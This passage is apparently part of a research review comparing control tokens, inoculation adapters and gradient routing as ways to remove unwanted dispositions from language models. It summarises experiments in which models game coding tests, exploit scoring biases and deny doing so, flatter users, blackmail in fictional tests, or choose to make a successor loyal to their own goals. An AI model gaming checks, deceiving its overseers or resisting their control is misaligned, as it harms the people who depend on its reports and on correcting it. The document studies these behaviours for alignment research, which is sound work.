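| Llama 3.1 70B | citing academic sources | emergent misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | technical vocabulary | emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | capital letters |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | emergent misalignment from sports advice |
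| Qwen3 32B | advertising products | emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | capital letters | hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B base | capital letters | agreeing with the user's mistakes |

The cipher is a capability, while the other unwanted traits are dispositions. To average across the setups, the researchers rescaled each trait so that 0 is its level before training. For the unwanted trait, 1 is its level after ordinary training on the mixed data. For the wanted trait, 1 is its level after training on data without the unwanted trait.

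On average, plain inoculation adapters strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. The confidence intervals are so wide that the size of any advantage over the best alternatives is uncertain, and results varied widely between setups. The comparison method favored the alternatives, though, because in the four setups with emergent misalignment, the researchers tried three prompts each for inoculation prompting and preventative steering and reported whichever worked best. They made only one inoculation adapter per setup.

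### Traits that no prompt can bring out

Inoculation prompts are little use when the model refuses to show the behavior or cannot show it. The last three setups in the table test whether adapters do better in these cases. In the cipher, the first letter of each word moves forward 7 places in the alphabet, the second 8, the third 9, and so on, with the shift starting over after it reaches 20, so the French word "bon" becomes "iww". Llama could not write in this cipher when told the rule.

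The researchers then trained the model on 50,000 French answers in the cipher, with no ordinary French words in the training text. With an inoculation adapter attached, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher. An inoculation prompt did not stop it from learning the cipher. The experiment shows that an adapter can prevent a model from learning a new capability while it learns something else from the same text.

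For hate speech, the inoculation adapter suppressed the trait, but the inoculation prompt did not because Qwen's safety training made the model refuse it. The Gemma model had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers first gave it a temporary adapter that made it do so. Otherwise, the inoculation adapter would have learned instruction-following along with the tendency to agree with mistakes. Only inoculation adapters reduced that tendency, and only partly. Preventative steering worked well in two of these three setups.

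The adapter worked even though, unlike the instructions that MacDiarmid and colleagues used, it contained no permission to cheat and no information about the situation. Making the behavior probable in advance therefore seems to be enough for inoculation to work, at least in supervised fine-tuning, the only kind of training these experiments covered.

### Do triggers remain after the adapter is gone?

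Removing an inoculation adapter should leave no prompt that can act as a trigger. To check this, the researchers wrote system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't ask for the unwanted trait. Some negated the inoculation prompt, some copied its sentence structure, some reused its key words, and some mentioned the subject of the training data, such as a prompt for sports advice saying that the assistant worked at an adventure sports retailer. Such prompts brought back the unwanted trait after inoculation prompting in all three setups tested, but none acted as a new trigger after training with a plain inoculation adapter.

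Handwritten prompts might miss triggers specific to adapters, so the researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one language model probes another in conversation. They used it to run 20 ten-turn conversations with each of four models. They then took the 50 messages that had produced the most harmful replies from each model and tested all of them on every model. On these messages, the models trained with inoculation adapters were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that few surprising triggers exist.

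The tests covered only surprising triggers. Prompts that openly asked for the unwanted trait could still elicit it after every method, including training on clean data, though the effect was smaller there. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning removes some of the original model's tendency to refuse.

### Adapters that respond to the input

Plain inoculation adapters keep relatively little of the wanted trait, and *Inoculation Adapters* tries to improve this with gates. A gate looks at the network's internal state x for each token and decides how strongly to apply the adapter:

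g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A LoRA adapter normally adds BAx to a layer, with A and B as its two thin matrices. The gated version adds B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), where ⊙ means that each component of Ax has its own gate value. The gates start half open and learn along with the task adapter, at 30 times its learning rate. The inoculation adapter itself stays frozen.

In a further variant, the same gate also controls the task adapter, in the opposite direction:

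B₁(g(x) ⊙ A₁x) + B₂((1 − g(x)) ⊙ A₂x)

The first term comes from the inoculation adapter and the second from the task adapter. If a gate value is 0.9, that component of the inoculation adapter acts at 90% of its strength and the matching component of the task adapter at 10%. After training, the developer removes the gates, and the task adapter acts at full strength on every input.

Both variants kept more of the wanted trait. The simple gate kept about as much as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly. The two-way gate kept about as much as ordinary training and suppressed the unwanted trait about as strongly as preventative steering. But a few weak triggers came back with the simple gate in one setup, and clear ones came back with the two-way gate in two of the three, though these were still much weaker than the triggers left by inoculation prompting.

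A possible reason is that the gates make the protection depend on the input. On inputs where a gate turns down the inoculation adapter, the task adapter has more of the unwanted trait left to learn, so it may learn the trait specifically for those inputs. If so, a design that combines the two methods can have the drawbacks of both.

### A token that the developer can delete

Another mixed design uses a token as the switch and makes that token removable. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, add a new word to a frozen model's vocabulary. The word has one vector for reading and one for writing, though some models use the same vector for both. They train only these vectors, which take up about 20 kilobytes, on roughly a thousand pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but only one has the unwanted trait. The training questions include,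 for example, whether an answer contains the trait the new word names.

They then fine-tune an adapter on 5,000 examples. Half show the unwanted trait and have the new word as their entire system prompt, while the other half don't show the trait and have various other prompts. The deployed model has no vectors for the word, so a user cannot type it. If the developer puts the vectors back, the trait returns, because removing them took away only the intended way to reach it. The trait is still in the model's other parameters, including the adapter.

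Africa and Holmes compared this method with GRAFT on three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. In the main tasks, the models learned from reckless advice or unpopular tastes in art, and the wanted trait was to include some historical background. GRAFT left less of the unwanted trait in 11 of 12 combinations of task and model. Compared with the deleted token, it kept more of the historical background on OLMo, but less on Qwen and far less on Gemma. After training on reckless sports advice, Gemma included historical background in 13% of answers with GRAFT and 89% with the deleted token. The prompts asked for neither trait, so both measures concern dispositions.

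The model trained with GRAFT probably lost the wanted trait because the bad examples also contained historical background, and GRAFT lets a flagged example update only the adapter that the developer will delete. A token doesn't restrict which parameters an example can update, so the wanted trait can survive when the developer deletes the token.

Further tasks included some of those that Wichers and colleagues had used for inoculation prompting:

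- After training on reward-hacking examples, all three models gamed the scoring slightly to moderately less with GRAFT than with the deleted token. Both methods did far better than ordinary training.
- After training on rude replies, GRAFT brought harassment scores (out of 100) down to 3.8 for Qwen and 4.8 or less for OLMo, compared with about 20 for both models with the deleted token.
- After training on code written only to pass a visible test, Gemma solved 32% of programming problems correctly with GRAFT and 63% with the deleted token. This is a loss of capability.

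The token also failed to stop models from agreeing with wrong answers to arithmetic problems. In 3 of the 11 combinations in these further tasks, GRAFT training went wrong or the resulting model was incoherent.

These results look different from those of Ward and colleagues partly because the tests gave the methods different information. GRAFT is designed mainly to cope with missing labels, but Africa and Holmes labeled every bad example, so their comparison did not test its main advantage. Unlike the arithmetic game, though, their comparison did test whether a method can keep a wanted trait that appears in the same examples as the unwanted one.

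They also tried inoculation adapters on the sports task. The adapters made the unwanted trait harder to bring back with an English prompt on two of the three models, but they erased the historical background. This agrees with the earlier finding that plain inoculation adapters keep less of the wanted trait.

Training the new word was necessary. When Africa and Holmes skipped this training and copied the vectors of "thing" instead, a user could bring back the trait in Qwen and Gemma by typing "thing". With the trained word, none of 21 typed prompts made sports or financial advice noticeably more dangerous than the original model's advice under the same prompt. Some prompts still brought out the trait in medical advice and tastes in art.

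### A token that marks where an adapter starts

A token and an adapter can also work together while the model is in use. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a LoRA adapter to review the main model's answers honestly. The adapter is off while the model answers. The software then adds a special token and an instruction to review the answer, and turns the adapter on. It later removes the review from the conversation, so the review cannot affect what the main model writes next.

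They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its scoring and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, the model never admitted to exploiting the biases when asked. With it, the reviews correctly identified 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and 95.3% of those that did not. Reviews by the ordinary Llama model, which had not learned the biases, identified 46.1% of the answers that exploited one.

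In one variant, the adapter affects only the special token and the text after it. This lets the computer reuse earlier computation on the conversation, so the review takes less computation. But overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%, perhaps because the adapter could no longer change how the network processed the answer under review. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once.

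The accuracy figures show that a token can mark the point where removable parameters take effect. They do not measure a disposition, because this design adds a behavior instead of removing one and the instruction asks for the review. A developer could try the same arrangement with an adapter that holds an unwanted disposition, and the main model would stay unchanged whenever the adapter was off.

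### No direct comparison in pretraining

All of these comparisons start from a pretrained model, so the direct evidence covers only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Turner proposed in 2025 to compare labels and routing on pretraining text about AI, but no published experiment appears to have tried control tokens and gradient routing on the same pretraining data. Roland and colleagues compared their routed modules with filtering, adapters, full fine-tuning and unlearning. *Steerable by Design* compares its pretrained control channel with prompts, changes to internal states and an ordinary model of the same size.

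The results may not carry over to pretraining. In GRAFT, the original model stays frozen, so deleting the forget adapter cannot erase anything the model already knew about cheating. If a developer routed documents about cheating during pretraining, the designated parameters might hold much of the model's knowledge about cheating as well as its disposition to cheat.

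## Which method better separates knowing about a behavior from being disposed to it?

If a model cheated less after a developer deleted those parameters, the developer could not tell whether it had lost the inclination to cheat or no longer knew how. They would need to measure both knowledge and disposition in the same model under the same conditions, which researchers have rarely done.

### Two scores and four outcomes

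The knowledge score could combine three tasks: describing ways to cheat on a coding test, recognizing which of two transcripts contains cheating, and predicting what a cheating model would do next. The disposition score is the share of ordinary tasks on which the model cheats unasked. Both scores need reference points, which come from a model trained on all the text without labels and a model trained with the text about cheating filtered out. With K for knowledge and D for disposition,

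knowledge kept = (K_method − K_filtered) / (K_all − K_filtered)

disposition removed = (D_all − D_method) / (D_all − D_filtered)

Suppose the model trained on all the text recognizes 90% of cheating and cheats on 9% of tasks, while the filtered model recognizes 60% and cheats on 3%. A method that yields 84% and 4% has kept 80% of the knowledge and removed 83% of the disposition. There are four possible outcomes:

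| | Disposition falls | Disposition stays |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge stays | The method has separated the two | The method has had no effect |
| Knowledge falls | The method has worked like a filter | The model still cheats but is worse at recognizing it |

The developer has to measure both scores on the model as people will use it, with either the good token in the input or the designated parameters removed. A model that recognizes cheating only when the bad token is in its input is a poor monitor if it runs with the good token.

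Scores for knowledge and disposition are easy to confuse. A model that refuses to discuss cheating will seem not to know about it, even if it does. Hu and colleagues saw knowledge mistaken for disposition when their classifier found frequent reasoning about reward in a small model trained on documents in which Claude never cheats. When they read the transcripts, they saw that the model was reciting facts from the documents instead of reasoning about the task. Prediction tasks can also mislead, because models can get better at predicting their own answers to single prompts without learning more about how they tend to behave across situations, as happened after training in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026).

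Some evidence suggests that recognition and conduct are separate inside the network. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) finds that the internal state of Gemma, an open model from Google, perfectly distinguishes invented entities from real ones, yet Gemma usually makes up facts about the invented ones. Llama has a similar internal arrangement but declines to answer. Recognition and conduct can still influence each other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), pushing Llama 3's internal state toward "harmful" made it refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions. In another task, however, pushing toward "harmful" and pushing toward "refuse" had opposite effects. If recognizing harm helps restrain a model, a method that removes the recognition could also weaken the restraint.

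### From a description to a behavior

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model that has only read about a behavior will start to show it. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, answers in German, and another replies to an adjective with its opposite. The text contained no example replies from any of the chatbots. Each test prompt contained a chatbot's name and a question but did not mention the chatbot's task.

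After training on many copies of a single description of each chatbot, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the rate rose to 17%. Larger models did better. The task was harder when the model had to combine two documents, one stating that a company called Latent made Pangolin and another stating that Pangolin answers in German. The best model then averaged 9% across the chatbots.

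Recalling the descriptions was much easier than acting on them. Even the smallest models learned to recall them about as well as the test allowed, but they mostly did not show the behavior described. The behavior they did show was not quite a disposition, because the prompt named the chatbot they were supposed to imitate.

Reinforcement learning then turned the knowledge into a disposition. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

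R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · German(y)

where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 and German(y) is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 steps, models that had read about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. Models that had read the same text without the Pangolin documents never discovered the bonus and earned about 0.95. The first group then tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

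The knowledge mattered because reinforcement learning can only reward behavior that a model produces. A model that answers in German once in a million attempts may never receive the bonus. If a description raises that rate to once in a hundred, the model will soon receive it, and training will make German more common.

Hu and colleagues saw something similar with reward hacking. After training on their documents and then on examples of helpful replies, their models showed very little reasoning about how to get reward. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning in a simple environment that encouraged cheating. All the models cheated more, but those that had read about Claude cheating reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. A developer who tested the models only before reinforcement learning would have missed this difference. It is unclear whether the documents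 had given the models knowledge that they later used in this training or a weak disposition that the training strengthened.

### Reading about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues looked for the same effect in pretraining. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about an AI system facing a high-stakes decision. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

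Each test question offered two actions. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Tice and colleagues wrote the invented documents around one set of questions and held back another set based on a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training text | Questions matched to the documents | Held-out questions |
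|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI often describe a system that considers the misaligned action before rejecting it. The model in the last row was therefore trained on much more text about misbehavior than the filtered model, yet it chose the misaligned action far less often. This suggests developers can lower a disposition by adding knowledge. But Tice and colleagues mainly measured what the models chose, and inferred from the training text what they knew. The matched questions were also very close to the training text, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about aligned AI still chose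 the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on 340 million tokens about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

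On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies scored in the expected order, with smaller gaps. The effect mostly disappeared in tests less like the documents. The two copies trained on the documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. On the other two, the copy trained on documents about aligned AI did better on blackmail, and the other copy did better on concern for human well-being. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acted as an agent, including coding problems it could pass only by cheating. OpenAI calls these early negative results and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

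Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had more success at Anthropic. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of the values the company wants it to have, and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's result may differ from OpenAI's because its training text explained reasons and character as well as choices, or because its later training targeted harmlessness.

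Kutasov and colleagues also measured knowledge by testing how well each model could recall facts from the constitution. Models that recalled more also committed less blackmail. This is one of the few cases in which researchers measured both knowledge and behavior in the same models. But the models had read different amounts of text, which could have improved recall and behavior independently. Recall also improved separately during later reinforcement learning, which did not improve the models' answers to open-ended questions about values.

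Another of their experiments suggests that how a model judges conduct is closely connected to how it acts. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misconduct in three fictional tests fell from 22% to about 1%, even though the training never put the model itself in a dilemma.

### Is the knowledge available under the good token?

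An advantage of control tokens is that the model trains on all the text, including the text a filter would remove. To predict the text that follows the bad token, the model has to store something about that text in its shared weights. However, the developer normally runs the model under the good token.

A perfectly trained model given the good token would continue a text in the same way as a perfectly trained model that had seen only the good part of the training data. With perfect training, control tokens therefore offer no more knowledge than filtering on inputs like those in the good text. For example, if every document that explains cheating carries the bad token, the ideal model given the good token writes as though those documents did not exist. Any advantage of control tokens must come from imperfect training or unfamiliar inputs, where the model may use under one token what it learned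 under the other.

The good token could even interfere with recognition, because it is evidence that the text after it is good. Suppose a user asks a model whether a post is offensive, and the post's wording is nine times as common in offensive posts as in harmless ones. If 10% of ordinary posts are offensive, the probability that this one is offensive is 50%. If only 1% of the posts that follow the good token are offensive, the probability is about 8%. A model that applied the token to the quoted post would miss many offensive ones. *Steerable by Design*, which has a separate channel for labels, might have the same problem.

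Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, come closest to measuring both knowledge of a behavior and disposition to it. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of the passages that a classifier scored at 0.5 or above for toxicity, and the opposite label before 90% of those that scored below 0.1. About 65% of all passages had no label. They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on two amounts of data.

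The measure of toxic output was the number of prompts, out of about 100,000, that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples. With the non-toxic label in front, the labeled models had 61% fewer such prompts than ordinary models. Without the label, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, so most of it depended on the label. The knowledge test was whether the models could tell if a post was offensive, intentionally insulting, lewd or aimed at a group. The labeled models scored 1.3% higher than the ordinary ones.

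These results don't establish that the disposition fell while the knowledge stayed intact, as a developer would want, because Prabhumoye and colleagues measured the lowest toxicity with the label but ran the detection tests without it. Each detection prompt also contained 32 solved examples, from which the model could learn much of what it needed. Their score depends only on whether the model ranks offensive posts above harmless ones, so it would not reveal whether the label made the model underestimate the offensiveness of all posts.

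Filtering also did better than expected. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced toxic passages with clean ones, detection rose by 2.5%, more than with labels. At 8.3 billion parameters, labels did slightly better than filtering, with a gain of 12.7% compared with 11.5%. When filtering improves detection, the filtered model has a higher knowledge score than the model trained on everything, and the formula for knowledge kept is meaningless. A useful test therefore needs a behavior that the model can learn about only from the text being filtered or labeled.

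In other experiments, filtering made models worse at detecting toxic text. When Prabhumoye and colleagues removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection fell by 8%. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) finds that filtering out toxic text makes a model both less likely to write it and worse at identifying it. The replacement text may explain why the first filter did no harm, but that filter also differed in removing passages rather than whole documents.

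*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) suggests another way to get both. Adding toxic text to pretraining made the base model more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to detect in the model's internal state. Steering that state away from toxicity then made the model's output less toxic than that of models that had seen less of this text. This supports keeping toxic text in pretraining, though detecting toxicity in a model's internal state is different from having the model point it out.

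A label can also affect which claims a model adopts. Berglund and colleagues prefixed each description of a chatbot with the name of one of two invented news sources that disagreed with each other. Other text in the training data agreed with the first source 90% of the time. When asked about chatbots that only the two sources had described, the model gave the first source's version every time. At 75% agreement, it did so 92% of the time. The model evidently learned to discount the less reliable source without being told to. However, this tested only recall, and early attempts to test whether the model would also act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

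No published experiment appears to have given a model the good token and then tested whether it can describe, recognize or predict the behavior that the bad token marks. Maini and colleagues used warning tags that rely on recognition, since the model has to predict a tag when text looks harmful, but they mainly reported how often the model complied with harmful requests.

### What the labels select

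With removable parameters, the result depends on what the developer labels. If the labels mark a document's topic, everything the model learns from that document goes into the same module. Removing a module for documents about cheating should therefore lower the scores for both knowledge and disposition, and reattaching it would restore both.

Labels for conduct, such as the flags that Ward and colleagues put on cheating answers, are narrower. Removing the forget adapter left their model's original weights unchanged, so any knowledge about cheating in those weights remained. Their method does not protect knowledge that the model first gains during the routed training. If the model discovers a new way to cheat and the monitor flags it, both the knowledge and the inclination go into the forget adapter, and the developer deletes them together.

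Even knowledge in the frozen weights may be inaccessible. Ward and colleagues' ablated 32-billion-parameter model never cheated when told to find loopholes, although the untrained model often did. In the transcripts, the ablated model always attempted an honest solution. The two models differed only in the retain adapter, so it must have suppressed the cheating. The adapter could have made the model ignore the instruction or made loopholes harder for it to notice. In the second case, the model would also be a worse monitor.

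No published study appears to have tested whether a model can still recognize a behavior after the parameters that learned it are ablated. Ward and colleagues could test this without further training by showing the ablated model some transcripts and asking which ones contain cheating.

In pretraining, a developer could label documents by the conduct they portray. A result from Hu and colleagues shows why this might work. They trained models on two sets of documents about reward hacking, and only the set in which Claude cheats tended to make models cheat more. A developer could route that set to removable parameters and let the rest of the network learn from the other set.

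Absorption might spoil this plan. An article that explains how to catch a cheating model resembles a story about one, so the designated parameters might absorb the article's knowledge too. The developer might be able to prevent this with the method of Shilov and colleagues, by labeling the explanatory text as wanted so that the network trains on it with the designated parameters switched off. Nobody appears to have tried this with a disposition.

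### Could ignorance make a model worse?

A model that has never read about reward hacking will probably cheat less at first, because cheating is less likely to occur to it. But if it finds a way to cheat during reinforcement learning, it lacks the background to infer that the developers would object. It may then draw the wrong lesson from the reward and be less likely to correct itself. Inoculation would also be harder, because an instruction that permits cheating in one exercise works only if the model understands what it permits.

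A model's beliefs about cheating affect what it learns from cheating. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues used documents that broke the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behavior to eliminate the wider misalignment that reward hacking caused. This only partly supports the argument against ignorance, because a model that knew nothing about reward hacking might also lack the harmful link. But the documents worked by giving the model more information about cheating, and nobody has shown that giving it less would work as well.

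OpenAI's results also favor giving models this knowledge. On every chat test, both copies trained on the extra documents scored at least as well as the copy without them, even though one copy's extra documents were only about AI systems misbehaving. OpenAI suggests that such text may make failures more salient, so that the model learns good conduct more efficiently afterward. Similarly, after post-training, Tice and colleagues' model with extra text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than their model with ordinary text. Neither experiment tested the case that matters most here, in which a model with no concept of cheating is then rewarded for cheating.

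In the discussion under Turner's post, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, one reader responded to Turner's distinction between knowing that deception exists and tending to deceive. The reader said they probably agreed about near-term models, but thought that deception by systems below human intelligence mattered little and that more capable systems would rediscover deception anyway. If that is right, a developer can only delay models from learning about deception, and has more reason to work on the disposition directly.

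Another reader suggested editing the dangerous text to make it safer instead of removing it. Tice and colleagues similarly propose adding text about aligned AI, putting existing discussions of misalignment in context and filtering out only the most harmful material.

For removable parameters, the objection applies mainly to topic labels, and only if training continues after ablation. A developer could keep the module attached during reinforcement learning and remove it at the end, so that the model has the knowledge while it learns. But the rest of the network might then depend on the module, or learn the disposition from it.

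### Measured and inferred

The evidence for each method has a gap on the knowledge side:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Labels in the input can lower a disposition | Measured, for toxic text and other behaviors |
| Models trained with labels can still recognize the behavior | Measured for toxicity, without the good label in the input |
| They can still recognize it under the good token | Inferred from the shared weights |
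| Removing parameters trained on a topic removes knowledge | Measured, for subjects such as biology and virology |
| It also removes any disposition learned from the same text | Inferred from the routing |
| Removing parameters trained on flagged conduct lowers the disposition | Measured, for reward hacking |
| The model can still recognize that conduct | Inferred from the frozen weights |

Routing flagged conduct to a forget adapter seems to separate the two better when the model already understood the behavior before fine-tuning, because the developer deletes only what the adapter learned during that training. When the knowledge comes from the labeled text itself, control tokens at least leave it in the deployed model, but the developer would have to check whether the model can use it without the bad token.

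## Which method is cheaper to set up and to revise?

With either method, the developer has to find the text that shows the behavior before putting a token in front of it or routing its updates. The methods differ in the work they add to training and to every use of the finished model, and in which later changes they make easy or hard.

### Labeling the text

In his 2025 post, Turner estimated what it would cost to have a language model label an entire pretraining set. For T tokens of text, with one label for every 100 tokens, the cost is

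cost = (T / 1,000,000) × (p_in + p_out / 100)

where p_in and p_out are the prices of a million tokens read and a million tokens written. Turner assumed 15 trillion tokens and prices of $0.075 and $0.30. His post puts the total at about $117,000, but the formula gives $1.17 million, so the printed figure is ten times too low. The total rises and falls with the prices. At $0.10 and $0.40, for example, it would be $1.56 million. The formula also leaves out the instructions that the labeling model has to read along with the text.

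Reading the text accounts for $1,125,000 of the $1.17 million, and writing the labels for only $45,000. Labeling a second behavior at the same time therefore adds about $45,000, but adding it a year later means paying for all the reading again. Running a keyword search first can reduce the cost. If only 1% of the text mentions AI systems, labeling that part costs about $12,000, although the search will miss stories that show the behavior without using the keywords.

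The developer can also label the data with a small classifier instead of paying for a language model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and processing a token without training takes about two. A classifier with m parameters therefore adds a fraction m/(3N) to the compute needed to train an N-parameter model. In the toxicity experiment of Korbak and colleagues, the classifier and the model both had about 124 million parameters, so labeling would have taken about a third as much compute as training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same classifier would add about 0.04%. Korbak and colleagues expect labeling to add little compute for large models, both for this reason and because developers can compress the classifier.

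Cheap labels may be inaccurate. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the dangerous documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Filtering with it would throw away over 8% of the training data. With gradient routing, the harmless documents it flags would train the designated parameters, and ablation would remove much of what the model had learned from them. With control tokens, the model would keep what it learned from those documents but associate it with the bad token.

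Neither method needs a label on every document. GRAM, which gives each subject its own module, removed knowledge much better than filtering did when half the labels were missing. Korbak and colleagues mention that the developers of Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. Prabhumoye and colleagues left about 65% of their passages unlabeled, and the label still greatly reduced toxic output. If the developer always supplies the good token, unlabeled bad text should do little harm, because the model never saw it after that token, but bad text mislabeled as good does more harm.

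### Extra training

Adding control tokens changes the training text but not the training code. It lengthens the text by about 5% with one control token per 20-token sentence, and by 1% with one per 100 tokens.

Gradient routing makes the model learn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues put the compute penalty of Selective Gradient Masking on general knowledge at 5% in some parts of their paper and 6% in others. They estimated it from a curve relating loss to compute, fitted to four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million parameters. On a $100 million training run, 5% is $5 million, over four times the corrected labeling estimate, and the developer still has to pay for labels. Nobody has measured the penalty on a run of that size.

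The penalty depends on how strictly the developer confines the material. The looser version learned biology much better, and before ablation the model had a 3% penalty on related subjects and did 1% better than an ordinary model on general knowledge. These percentages all concern knowledge, and no comparable figures exist for routing a disposition during pretraining.

In the experiments on web pages, code and scientific papers, GRAM's added modules increased the model's compute per token. Roland and colleagues shortened the training to keep total compute equal to that of one ordinary run. For the children's stories, they made the core smaller instead and kept the number of training steps the same. That model did as well on general stories as an ordinary model would have done with 94% of the compute. Models trained on filtered data reached 96% on the same measure, so most of the shortfall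 did not come from routing.

Routing also complicates the training code. Large training runs add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. If some of those batches contain virology and others contain general text, a simple sum would let the general text change the virology module. Filling each update with only one kind of text avoids this, but the model learns less well. In a test of models with 200 million parameters, a GRAM model trained this way had a compute ratio of 0.75 on the subjects it kept. The ratio rose to 1.11 when Roland and colleagues mixed kinds of text within each update and froze the appropriate parameters for each small batch. Mixed updates also raised an ordinary model's ratio from 0.76 to 1.00, with no need for freezing. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the engineering effort could discourage large AI developers.

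GRAM's fivefold saving over filtering comes from producing five versions of a model in one training run instead of five. The saving grows with the number of versions, so a developer who wants one model with a disposition and one without it would save only half. A developer who wants only the model without it would save nothing, since filtering also takes one run to produce a single model. Control tokens also produce every version in one run, so this saving is no reason to prefer modules to tokens.

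### Running the model

A control token at the start of a 1,000-token request adds only 0.1% to the text the model has to process. The models trained by Korbak and colleagues write a control token before every sentence, so the tokens take up about 5% of their output. The search that Maini and colleagues use with their warning tags requires even more computation because it develops several continuations at once. Inoculation prompting adds no computation at use, because the developer leaves the instruction out after training.

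Modules take up memory. The four in GRAM's 800-million-parameter model add about 25% to its size, whereas five filtered models would take up five times the space of one. Each module adds about 6% to computation, but only when it is switched on. Permanently deleting a module frees that memory and computation, while a control token has to accompany every request for as long as the model is in use.

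Tokens make it easier to serve different users at once, because requests with different tokens can go through the same weights. Requests that need different modules can also share a GRAM model, but the software has to switch on the right modules for each request.

### Four kinds of revision

Suppose a company has trained a model with one of these methods, treating every attempt to game a coding test as cheating. The company might later want to switch the disposition to cheat off or on, change its strength, redraw the line between cheating and acceptable shortcuts, or make another disposition, such as flattery, adjustable too.

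| Revision | Control token | Removable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off or on | Change the token. Measured for toxic writing, a disposition | Detach or reattach them. Measured for knowledge and for reward hacking, a disposition |
| Change the strength | Vary the share of requests that carry each token. Inferred | Scale their output. Measured for knowledge, inferred for dispositions |
| Redraw the behavior | Relabel the text and train again. Inferred | Relabel the text and train again. Inferred |
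| Add another | Train further with a new token. Measured for dispositions, with mixed results | Train a new adapter. Measured for knowledge and dispositions |

Switching is cheap with both methods. Neither requires further training, provided that the developer set the switch up in advance.

The company can set the average rate of cheating by varying the token from request to request, but each reply still comes from one extreme or the other. Scaling a module adjusts the strength in every reply, and in GRAM it restored knowledge smoothly.

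A disposition might not follow the dial so evenly. Suppose the module raises the log-odds of cheating from −4 to 0 as its weight t goes from 0 to 1. The probability of cheating is then

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 4t))

which is 1.8% with the module off and 50% with it fully on. At half strength it is about 12%, less than half of the 26% midway between the two extremes. The company would have to test several settings to find the one it wanted, though it would not have to train anything.

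Changing which behaviors count as bad takes more work than other revisions. Suppose the company decides that writing expected answers directly into a program is acceptable in a quick prototype. Its model has learned one distribution for everything marked with the bad token, or has stored everything flagged as cheating in one module, so the company can't use either switch to allow one kind of cheating while holding back the rest. It has to relabel the text and train again. If the labels came from scores, as they did for Korbak and colleagues, the company can avoid some of the labeling work by moving the threshold t, which changes which passages count as bad without rescoring them. But a new threshold helps only if the passages the company wants to reclassify have different scores from the rest.

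A developer who expects such changes can divide the behavior more finely from the start. Separate modules for four kinds of cheating would give 16 combinations, so the developer could carry out many decisions about what to allow by switching modules on or off. Roland and colleagues measured their large model with none of its four modules on, with one on, and with all four on. Since performance held up with all four, it is reasonable to infer that the other combinations would work too.

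They also tried up to 20 topics on children's stories. The compute ratio stayed near 0.88 on general stories and around 0.9 on the topics they kept. On the topics they removed, it was between 0.65 and 0.74, rising somewhat with the number of modules. They attribute the rise to having less text per topic, since they split a fixed 20% of the training text among the topics. Several control tokens could divide a behavior in the same way. With either method, the developer has to guess which divisions will be needed later, and topics already labeled in a story collection are easier to separate than kinds of cheating that often occur together.

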